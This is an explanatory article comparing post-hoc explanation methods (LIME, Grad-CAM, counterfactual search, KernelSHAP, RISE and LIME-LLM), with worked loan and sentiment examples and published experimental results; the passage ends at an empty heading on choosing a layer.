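# LIME, Grad-CAM and white-box counterfactual explanations compared

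## Access to the model and forms of explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision produced after training, without altering the model. Such explanations are in demand because modern machine-learning models are too large for anyone to follow by reading them. A bank may refuse a loan, or a hospital system may flag a scan, based on a calculation with millions of parameters. Three approaches to explaining a single decision have drawn particular attention. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which runs the model on altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), which uses values inside an image-recognition network to produce a heat map of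 the regions that counted towards a label. Counterfactual methods look for a small change to the input that would have changed the decision.

### Scores, gradients and feature maps

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of several classes. The decision follows from the highest score, or from a cut-off on one of them. Take an invented loan model with two inputs, annual income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds. It computes

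$$z = 0.1 \times \text{income} - 0.2 \times \text{debt} - 2$$

and converts z into an approval score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The bank approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 has z = −1 and a score of 0.27, so the bank refuses.

The gradient of the score is the list of rates at which the score changes when each input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For this applicant, the rates are about +0.020 per extra thousand pounds of income and −0.039 per extra thousand pounds of debt. These rates hold only near the applicant's current income and debt. If the income rate stayed constant, the applicant would need about £11,750 more to reach 0.5, but the formula gives £10,000 because the curve steepens on the way. For a neural network, software computes the gradient exactly by working backwards from the score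 through every layer, which requires the network's weights. A decision tree has no useful gradient. If its rule is "approve above £35,000", the score is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Grad-CAM also requires a network with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The results form a grid called the filter's feature map, and each number in it is an activation. Suppose an image has three identical rows, each reading 0, 0, 1, 1, with the left half dark and the right half bright. A filter with the weights −1 and +1 turns every row into 0, 1, 0. Its feature map is a three-by-three grid with a column of ones down the middle, marking the boundary between dark and bright. Real networks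 stack many such layers, each applying its filters to the previous layer's maps, and the deeper maps respond to more complicated patterns on a coarser grid. In VGG, an image network from the mid-2010s that Selvaraju and colleagues used in many of their experiments, the last convolutional maps measure 14 by 14.

### What a method needs from the model

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the ability to read the model's gradients, activations or weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) makes the same distinction for outside auditors of AI systems.

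Both black-box and white-box access come in degrees. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of search algorithms, distinguishes access to the prediction function, to gradients and to the complete internals. Of the 29 algorithms in its table, ten need only the prediction function, nine need gradients and eight need the complete internals, usually because they trace the branches of a decision tree or pass the whole model to a mathematical solver. The other two can use either outputs or gradients. For black-box access, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing, treats access to log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's scores) as a separate level above access to outputs alone. This matters in practice because an interface that returns only "approved" or "refused" hides most of the small changes in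 score that a method could learn from.

Gradients can also be estimated with black-box access. Anyone who can query the loan model can raise the income from 30 to 31, see the score rise from 0.269 to 0.289, and infer a rate of about 0.020 per unit of income. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes this approximation by differences as a prominent technique among people who attack models. It becomes difficult when a model has many inputs, because each input value needs an extra query. The loan model needs two extra queries, while a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels needs 268,203.

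### What a method returns

An attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For the refused applicant, one attribution is the breakdown of z into +3 from income, −2 from debt and a fixed −2. A counterfactual is an altered input, close to the original, that produces a different chosen output. For this applicant, an income of £40,000 would be enough, as would a debt of £5,000 with the income unchanged. The breakdown does not plainly show the applicant what would be enough, and the £40,000 figure alone does not show that debt played any part.

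Verma and colleagues illustrate the same gap with an applicant called Alice. "CreditScore was too low" explains why the bank refused her, while advice to raise her income by $10,000 or take a master's degree explains what she could do next. They list combining the two kinds of answer as an open research problem, because a counterfactual does not identify the main reason for the original decision.

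The form of an explanation does not depend on the access to the model used to produce it, so methods need to be classified by both. Random counterfactual search, for example, needs only the model's outputs. It tries altered inputs at growing distances from the original until the model's decision changes. An intervention on activations needs access to the network's internals, because it sets a value inside the network and measures the effect on the output.

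| What the method needs | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | LIME | Random counterfactual search |
| Gradients with respect to the input (white-box) | The gradient itself, read as a list of scores | Gradient-based counterfactual search |
| Feature maps and the gradients with respect to them (white-box) | Grad-CAM | – |
| Control over activations (white-box) | Interventions that measure how much each internal unit matters | Interventions that look for an internal change that flips the decision |

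Interventions appear twice because the same operation can serve either purpose. They fit both definitions only loosely, because they score or alter a state of the network rather than part of the input. Anyone with the weights can intervene by running a copy of the network with the chosen activation overwritten.

The original Grad-CAM paper has a section on "counterfactual explanations", in which Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient so that the heat map marks regions whose removal would make the network more confident in a given class. The method still belongs in the attribution column because it produces a heat map without generating an altered image or checking whether the network's decision changes.

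### Why people group Grad-CAM with LIME

LIME and Grad-CAM both explain a single decision after training, leave the model unchanged, and return attributions. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, group them together because each offers a simplified approximation of a more complicated decision function. Verma and colleagues also name both as traditional explanation methods, although the same review calls Grad-CAM model-specific and LIME model-agnostic, meaning applicable to any kind of model.

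"Black box" can describe a model that is too complicated to understand, or it can describe a method's access to that model. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, use the phrase in the first sense, so every post-hoc method counts as "black-box explanation". *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) similarly describes gradient methods as ways to explain a black box, assuming that the black box is differentiable. In the second sense, this is close to a contradiction, because most gradient methods take their gradients from inside the model.

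Some papers also use "white box" for a transparent model, such as a small decision tree, whose reasoning a person can follow directly. A deep network is opaque in that sense even when its owner can inspect every weight.

Grad-CAM is a white-box method because it needs access to the model's internals. It weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer using the gradient of a class score with respect to those maps, and a remote service that returns only labels or scores provides neither the maps nor the gradient. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, classify Grad-CAM as white-box and LIME as black-box.

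Grad-CAM also depends on the model's architecture. It needs spatial feature maps, so it can't explain a random forest trained on loan records, which has none. It works without retraining on a wide range of convolutional networks, including those that write captions or answer questions about pictures. Its predecessor, CAM, worked only on networks with a particular final stage, and other networks had to be modified and retrained first.

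Published labels are not always a reliable guide to the model access a method requires. The survey by Bodria and colleagues classifies DiCE, a counterfactual method by Mothilal and colleagues, as model-agnostic, while the review by Verma and colleagues classifies it as gradient-based and limited to differentiable models. Practitioners have to check which quantities their chosen implementation needs from the model.

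### Counterfactuals "without opening the black box"

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning. Its title seems to promise black-box access. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote with European data-protection law in mind and were concerned with the people who receive automated decisions. A refused applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan can act on that information or contest the decision without understanding the model, and the lender need not reveal trade secrets.

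A loan applicant can be told that an income of £45,000 would have changed the decision without seeing inside the model, but someone has to compute that figure. Wachter and colleagues start from altered values and adjust them step by step until the model returns the desired score and the values are close to the originals. They use Adam, a gradient-based optimiser ordinarily used to train neural networks, and attribute the efficiency of the search to the differentiability of leading models. Whoever computes the explanation this way therefore needs white-box access to the model.

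White-box access suits a lender that owns its model, and *The Intriguing Relation* regards it as the more realistic assumption for people who produce explanations. A consumer group probing the lender from outside would have to search for counterfactuals using only the model's outputs. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) says that finding good counterfactuals efficiently for a black-box model can be very difficult, and recommends using the model's internals whenever they are available.

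### Faithfulness and flexibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation agrees with what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible to people. For example, if a classifier has learned to recognise a class by a watermark on the training photographs, a faithful heat map highlights the watermark. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, point out that human judges may rate such a map poorly even though it is faithful.

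An explanation short enough to read cannot be completely faithful. The papers that introduced LIME and Grad-CAM both concede that a fully faithful explanation would amount to a description of the whole model. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ask for local faithfulness, meaning agreement with the model's behaviour near the input in question. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because explanations may never meet a yes-or-no standard.

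Low faithfulness comes from how a method chooses which queries to send and compresses the answers into a few scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the answers themselves are a true record of how the system behaves.

Flexibility is the range of models, data types and access conditions a method can work with. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) defines one part of it, "model flexibility", as the ability to work with any kind of model, and adds that a model-agnostic method lets a user compare different models with the same tool. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) stresses that builders can choose whatever model suits the task without checking whether an explanation method exists for it. White-box methods are less flexible because they cannot be used when an owner withholds the model's internals for security reasons.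 Cai and Wunder also note that a gradient-based method cannot explain a tree-based model without adjustment.

The choice between the methods therefore turns on a trade: how much faithfulness does access buy, and how much flexibility does it cost?

Cai and Wunder's method, GEEX, estimates gradients from outputs alone by adding random noise to images on a path between a reference image and the real one. They compared it with LIME and two white-box methods: integrated gradients, which adds up true gradients along such a path, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. GEEX and LIME each had 5,000 queries per explanation. They scored each explanation by removing pixels, most important first, and averaging the proportional fall in the model's confidence, so a higher score is better.

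On a small network for handwritten digits, access to the model's internals gave no advantage, with GEEX scoring 0.947 and integrated gradients 0.943. On Inception V3, a much larger network for photographs, integrated gradients scored highest at 0.881, compared with 0.795 for GEEX and 0.693 for LIME. SmoothGrad, which has the same access as integrated gradients, scored 0.378, slightly worse than removing pixels at random (0.400).

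Cai and Wunder blame saturation for that failure. In the loan model, an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 10 scores 0.998, almost entirely because of the income. Yet the gradient for income is only about 0.0002, because the score is already near its maximum. Anyone who reads that gradient as an attribution will conclude that income hardly mattered.

The ranking also depends on what replaces a removed pixel. Those photograph scores used pixels from a blurred copy. With random values instead, SmoothGrad rose to 0.856, well above random removal (0.743) but still below LIME (0.884). Integrated gradients ranked first with both replacements. GEEX's score approached that of integrated gradients as the number of queries grew, so at least part of the benefit of model access on the large network was needing fewer queries.

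## Explaining a prediction by querying the model with LIME

LIME queries the model a few thousand times and uses the outputs to compute a short list of weights, one for each part of the input that a reader can recognise. The user must make a choice at every step, and most of LIME's known failures result from one of those choices.

### The algorithm, step by step

LIME first divides the input into parts. These are the distinct words of a text, the columns of a table, or the superpixels of an image, which are patches of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The model may work on something different, such as lists of numbers that stand for words, so Ribeiro and colleagues keep a separate description for the reader. For an input with d parts, this description is a row of d ones and zeros. The original is all ones, and a zero marks a part that LIME has switched off.

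LIME then creates perturbations by switching parts off at random. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the public code does this for text. For each sample, the program draws a number s between 1 and d and deletes every occurrence of s distinct words chosen at random. For an image, the original method paints the chosen superpixels grey. For a table, the default code divides each column into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data, draws a bin at random for every column, and draws a value inside that bin. A column counts as "on" if its new value falls in the same bin as the original.

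Next, LIME sends every perturbation z to the model and records f(z), the score for the class it is explaining. Each sample also gets a weight that depends on its distance D from the original input x:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This formula is the kernel, and σ is its width. A small σ gives distant samples almost no weight, while a very large σ weights all samples about equally. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images.

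The last step fits the surrogate g, a simple model that takes the ones and zeros (written z′) as its input. In general form, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad L(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here G is the family of simple models allowed, L is the weighted squared error of the surrogate, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the original paper, G contains linear models, and Ω is zero for a model with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for any other. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate. They select K parts with Lasso, a regression that penalises large weights and so pushes many of them to zero, and then fit the weights of those parts by least squares. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using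 5,000 samples, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one from the Inception image network took around ten minutes.

### A worked example: "not bad"

Suppose a sentiment model scores texts from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and we want to explain its score for "not bad". Keeping or removing each of the two words gives only four possible inputs, so LIME's regression can be done by hand without random sampling.

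| Text | Score | Equal weights | Kernel weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

With equal sample weights, the surrogate's weight for a word is the average score of the texts that contain it minus the average score of the texts that lack it. For "not" this is 0.60 − 0.30 = +0.30. For "bad" it is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.

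In the last column, a sample's weight halves with each deleted word. The kernel gives these weights when D² is the number of deleted words and σ is about 1.2. With weighted averages, "not" now gets 0.667 − 0.233 = +0.43 and "bad" gets 0.567 − 0.433 = +0.13.

Yet deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the score by 0.4, from 0.8 to 0.4. Neither surrogate gives "bad" a weight close to that drop, and the first gives it a weight of zero. LIME weights can therefore mislead anyone who uses them to decide what to change.

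The reason is that the two words interact. On its own, "bad" lowers the score by 0.4 (from 0.5 to 0.1), but after "not" it raises the score by 0.4. A linear surrogate has only one weight for "bad", so it has to average these opposite effects. If all samples are weighted equally, it does not even reproduce the original prediction, giving "not bad" a score of 0.6. A surrogate with an extra term for the pair would be exact. It would start from 0.5, subtract 0.1 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", and add 0.8 if both are present. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly fifty variants and lists several that can model interactions. QLIME fits a quadratic surrogate and LIMEtree fits a regression tree. Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, returns rules, such as "not bad" indicating a positive review. Such surrogates can represent interactions, but a long list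 of pairs is much harder to read than a list of words.

The weights in this example also depend heavily on the kernel's width. As the kernel narrows, the two weights approach +0.7 and +0.4, the effects of deleting each word alone. These add up to 1.1, so the surrogate then gives the empty text an impossible score of −0.3. With a narrow kernel, a weight measures the effect of deleting one word from the full text, while with a wide kernel it measures the word's average effect across many shortened versions. Both measures are reasonable, but readers can't tell from a bar chart of the weights alone which one it shows.

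### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that are small by today's standards, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. In one experiment, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. They knew which words each model used, so they could measure what share of them an explanation recovered. LIME recovered more than 90% on average for both kinds of model. A greedy method that removes the most influential word, then the next, did substantially worse on the trees, where deleting one word often doesn't change the prediction.

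This kind of recall measures only which words an explanation includes, not their weights. An explanation of "not bad" with weights of +0.43 and +0.13 would have full recall.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people choose between models. They trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, one on the raw posts and the other on posts stripped of many words that would be no use outside the newsgroups. The classifier trained on raw posts was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). It had learned from words in the headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

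Crowd workers with no training in machine learning then saw explanations of up to six words for each of six posts, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. They were good at picking the cleaned one, and did best with LIME explanations of posts selected to cover many different important words. In a follow-up, workers marked words they thought the worse classifier should not use, and retraining it without those words improved its accuracy on the web pages. This is good evidence that LIME can expose a crude fault that can't be seen in test accuracy.

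The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 images in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no comparison group, so part of the change may come from seeing the same pictures and answering the same questions twice. The fault was also obvious, and nearly half the students suspected it before they saw any explanation.

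### Kernel width

Mathematical analyses have worked out what LIME returns for models simple enough to understand without it, and many of the results are reassuring. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that, with enough samples, LIME's default code for tables gives a weight of zero to any column the model never uses, and that for a linear model each weight is proportional to the model's own coefficient. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau considered a model that outputs yes if a review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave large weights to those three words and weights near zero to the rest. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that when the model is smooth, the weights LIME gets from black-box queries resemble integrated gradients, a white-box method, summed over each superpixel.

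The width of the kernel can distort LIME's explanations. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a simplified version of the method. They took a model with ten inputs that computes 10 times the first minus 10 times the second and ignores the others. With a width of 1, LIME gave the first two inputs weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends on them equally strongly. With a width of 0.53, the second input disappeared from the explanation.

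The default code for tables weights its samples differently, and there the width doesn't affect the explanation's weights if the model is linear, but does if it is non-linear. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a smooth regression model on wine data and found a column whose weight changed sign as the width varied. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same for text. In one review, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, including at the default of 0.25. A user can't tell from a single explanation whether a slightly different width would have reversed the sign of a weight.

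At its default width, the text kernel is also less local than the method's name suggests. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula computes the weight from the share of words deleted, and it gives a review missing half its words about half the weight of the complete review.

Nobody has a principled rule for choosing the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large values for tables and think the default is satisfactory, while Mardaoui and Garreau regard the default for text as unsatisfactory in many respects. Among the variants that Knab and colleagues review, OptiLIME searches for a width that balances the surrogate's accuracy against its stability between runs, and Kernel-LIME adapts the width while it fits the surrogate. A wide kernel avoids some of the erratic behaviour, but it can also average away an effect that is large for the input being explained, as the "not bad" example shows.

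### KernelSHAP and RISE

KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, solves almost the same regression as LIME, but with sample weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. A word's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding that word, when the words are added to an empty text one at a time in every possible order.

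In "not bad", the word "not" changes the score by −0.1 if it is added first and by +0.7 if it is added second, so its value is the average, +0.3. "Bad" changes the score by −0.4 if it is added first and by +0.4 if it is added second, so its value is 0. Adding both values to the empty text's score of 0.5 gives 0.8, the score of the full text.

For an input with M parts, a sample in which s of them are present gets the weight

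$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}$$

The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the surrogate to match the model on the empty input and on the original. Samples with almost all or almost none of the parts get the largest finite weights. LIME's kernel instead gives large weights only to samples close to the original.

KernelSHAP removes the arbitrary kernel width and guarantees that the contributions add up, but interactions are still a problem. The word "bad" still gets a contribution of 0 even though deleting it would halve the score. Shapley values are designed to average over all the orders in which words can be added, so a reader who wants the effect of one deletion needs a different measure.

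RISE, which Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced in 2018, explains a prediction without fitting a surrogate model. It makes thousands of copies of an image, each covered by a random mask, and records the model's score for each copy. Each mask is a coarse grid of visible and hidden cells, smoothly enlarged to the size of the image. The importance of a pixel is the average score over the copies in which that pixel was visible. These values form a heat map, which RISE produces without dividing the image into superpixels.

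RISE's scores are closely related to LIME's weights. For the text "not bad", RISE's average is 0.60 for "not" and 0.45 for "bad", and the average over all four texts is 0.45. Subtracting this overall average from each word's score and doubling the result gives +0.30 and 0, which are LIME's weights when all samples are weighted equally. Garreau and von Luxburg derive the general version of this relation for tabular data when the kernel is very wide.

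### Number of samples and variation between runs

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same input give somewhat different weights, though the differences shrink with more samples. Two papers, one by Garreau and von Luxburg and one by Mardaoui and Garreau, prove that the weights settle around fixed values and calculate how many samples are enough to guarantee it. The guarantee is useless as a practical guide. For text, the required number grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and also contains the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, that factor alone exceeds 10<sup>69</sup>.

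In practice, far fewer samples can be enough. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, using the default 5,000 samples each time, and the results clustered around the values their theory predicted. For longer texts or narrower kernels, it is sensible to repeat the explanation and check how much the weights vary. A word whose weight changes sign between runs should not be used to explain the decision.

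Some instability comes from binning rather than random sampling. In LIME's default code for tabular data, the explanation depends only on the bins that the input falls into. Suppose one bin for income runs from £25,000 to £50,000. Applicants with incomes of £26,000 and £49,000 get the same explanation if their other values also share bins. Applicants with incomes of £49,900 and £50,100 may get quite different explanations, even if the model scores them almost identically. The surrogate gives the same score to every input within a set of bins, but the model's score usually varies there, so the surrogate cannot match the model at every point, however many samples LIME draws.

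Several variants of LIME are designed to give more stable explanations. S-LIME estimates how many samples it needs for a stable result. DLIME replaces random sampling with clusters of real training data, so it returns the same explanation every time. BayLIME uses Bayesian regression, which can combine the samples with prior knowledge about which parts of the input matter.

It is hard to say which of these variants works best. Knab and colleagues classify them without measuring them against one another, and found no public code for half of them. Many of the papers they reviewed compare a new variant only with the original LIME. Papers that include another variant often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because their code is available. The "not bad" calculation also shows a limit of stability. It uses all four possible texts, so it gives the same answer every time, but with equal weights that answer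 is still 0 for "bad".

### What replaces a removed part

To estimate how much a part of an input contributes to a prediction, LIME runs the model on the input without that part, and has to put something in its place. Choosing the replacement is difficult in a different way for each kind of data.

In tables, the replacement comes from the random bins, and the number of bins can determine whether a column appears in the explanation. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg show that a column's weight is the model's coefficient multiplied by the average difference between the mean of the input's bin and the means of the other bins. The loan model from the previous section adds 0.1 to z for every thousand pounds of income. If incomes in the training data are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an applicant with an income of 55 falls in the third of four bins. The bin means are 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and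 87.5, so the average difference is 16.7 and income gets a weight of +1.67. With five bins, the applicant falls in the middle one, the differences cancel, and income gets a weight of 0. Garreau and von Luxburg show this effect in a linear model with ten columns, where going from four bins to five brought every weight close to zero.

KernelSHAP uses no bins. For a linear model, it multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, which here gives 0.1 × (55 − 50) = +0.5.

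The random bins cause two further problems. LIME draws each column separately, so the samples can contain combinations that never occur, such as a very young applicant with forty years of employment. The kernel also measures distance by counting the columns whose bin has changed, so a sample that differs greatly in only one column counts as close. LIME can therefore give a column a positive weight when the model is flat around the input, because the score rises far away in the same bin of that column. Garreau and von Luxburg found such artefacts with decision trees and expect them to be less visible when there are many columns.

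In images, a grey patch is a visible object with edges, and a network may react to it. Some properties also can't be isolated in one part of an image and removed. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no selection of superpixels can explain. The repairs reviewed by Knab and colleagues include SLICE, which blurs superpixels by an adjustable amount instead of painting them over, and DSEG-LIME, which uses a large segmentation model to divide the image into parts that make more sense to people.

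Many older text classifiers represent a document by the frequency of each word, scaled so that the vector of frequencies has a fixed length. Deleting a word, as LIME does, therefore raises the values of all the others. Mardaoui and Garreau found that this distortion is mostly harmless for a linear model of this kind, because it multiplies every weight in the explanation by about 1.36. Modern language classifiers are trained on complete sentences, so their scores for fragments may mean little.

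### LIME-LLM: rewriting instead of deleting

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) replaces deleted words with fluent alternatives written by a large language model. For each sample, the method fixes which words must stay unchanged and prompts the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, to fill the remaining slots. Half of the samples use fillings meant to preserve the classifier's decision, and half use fillings meant to change it. The method then fits a weighted linear surrogate, as LIME does, but uses only 20 samples per explanation instead of thousands.

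Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 short texts, 50 from each of three datasets, with classifiers based on the BERT language model. They used ROC-AUC and PR-AUC to compare the weights with the words people had marked as the reasons for the correct label. ROC-AUC is the probability that a marked word gets a higher weight than an unmarked one, so random weights would score about 0.5. PR-AUC depends more on whether the highest-ranked words are among those marked.

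| Dataset | Measure | LIME | Integrated gradients | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | ROC-AUC | 0.510 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| | PR-AUC | 0.366 | 0.483 | 0.425 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | ROC-AUC | 0.336 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| | PR-AUC | 0.234 | 0.491 | 0.485 |
| Grammatical errors (CoLA) | ROC-AUC | 0.255 | 0.540 | 0.598 |
| | PR-AUC | 0.210 | 0.402 | 0.457 |

LIME-LLM had a higher ROC-AUC than integrated gradients on all three datasets, even though integrated gradients had white-box access. Its PR-AUC was lower for sentiment, slightly lower for hate speech, and higher for grammar. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the lower scores to LIME-LLM rewriting whole phrases, which spreads importance over several words where people had marked only one or two.

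The advantage depends on which language model writes the replacements. With GPT-4.1, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.578 on sentiment and 0.550 on hate speech, both below the scores for integrated gradients. With Gemini 3 Flash, it stayed above the integrated gradients scores on all three datasets.

The comparison with the original LIME is harder to interpret. LIME should score about 0.5 if deleting words only produced noise. It scored 0.336 and 0.255, so it tended to rank the marked words below the others. This suggests a systematic cause, perhaps in how the comparison treats negative weights. The reported gain of 135% on the grammar dataset is relative to LIME's very low score there.

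A more basic objection is that agreement with human reasons does not measure faithfulness. A heat map that highlights a watermark can be correct about the model even though a person would not give that reason. For the newsgroup classifier, an explanation that listed religious words would score well but hide the classifier's reliance on "Posting". Mihaila and colleagues also kept only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, which excluded many of the cases where its reasons are most likely to differ from a person's.

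LIME-LLM's design adds to this concern. It prioritizes masking words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and Mihaila and colleagues refined its prompts on examples with marked reasons, some of which a Claude model had written. The language model's judgment of which words matter can therefore shape the samples before the classifier scores any of them. Mihaila and colleagues also report in an appendix that the human annotators for sentiment and grammar verified reasons that a language model had drafted. The higher scores may reflect better probing of the classifier, but they could also arise because two language models make similar predictions about which words people would choose.

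The method is slower than deleting words but practical for a small number of decisions. The 150 explanations took 58 minutes with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 23 seconds each. All the tests used single sentences or similarly short texts, and Mihaila and colleagues leave open how well it would work on longer documents.

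## Explaining an image classification with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM extends an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM's arithmetic is simple enough that you can see exactly what a bright region in a heat map means. Most objections to Grad-CAM concern networks where that arithmetic no longer holds.

### Class activation mapping

CAM works on networks that end with global average pooling and one final layer. The pooling reduces each feature map from the last convolutional layer to its average. The final layer has a separate set of weights for each class. To get a class's score, it multiplies each average by the corresponding weight and adds up the products.

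Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that the two sums can run in either order. If $A^k$ is feature map k, with Z cells, and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class c, the score is

$$y_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The bracket on the right gives one number for each cell of the grid, and together these numbers form the class activation map. Their average is the score (apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the image), so each cell's number shows exactly what that cell contributed. The weights differ between classes, so the maps do too. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" is brightest on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part.

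Many networks of the time did not end this way. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of three of them (AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet), added a new convolutional layer and a pooling layer, and retrained them on 1.3 million photographs. The share of photographs with a wrong top label rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, although two extra convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's share to 44.9%. Retraining also means that the heat map describes the new network, which may not be the one its owner wanted to explain.

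### Replacing the weights with gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues avoided the retraining by estimating the weights from gradients. Grad-CAM runs the image through the unmodified network and stores the feature maps of the chosen layer. It then takes the score $y_c$ of one class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and works backwards to find the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every map. The weight of a map is the average of its gradients:

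$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero by a function called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

In a network that ends in global average pooling, raising any cell of map k by one unit raises the score by $w_k^c/Z$. Every gradient in the map therefore equals $w_k^c/Z$, as does their average, so Grad-CAM produces the same picture as CAM. In other networks, the gradients can differ from cell to cell, and averaging discards those differences.

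Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. Grad-CAM can also explain an answer to a question about a picture, using the answer's score instead of a class score. When the question is about the colour of a fire hydrant in a photograph, the map for "red" covers the lower part of the hydrant and the map for "yellow" covers the cap.

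To turn the result into a picture, software enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring cells. If the map is 14 by 14 and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the smooth outline of a bright region comes from the interpolation. The software also rescales the values so that the largest is 1, which removes any information about how strong the evidence is.

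An experiment in the longer version of the Grad-CAM paper shows why the rescaling matters. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat, so that VGG labelled it "airliner" with a probability of 0.9999 and gave "tiger cat" a probability of about 10<sup>−16</sup>. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat, which they take as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to this kind of adversarial attack. The result also means that a map for a class with almost no probability can look as convincing as a map for the predicted class, so a reader needs to see the probability next to the picture.

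### Choosing a layer

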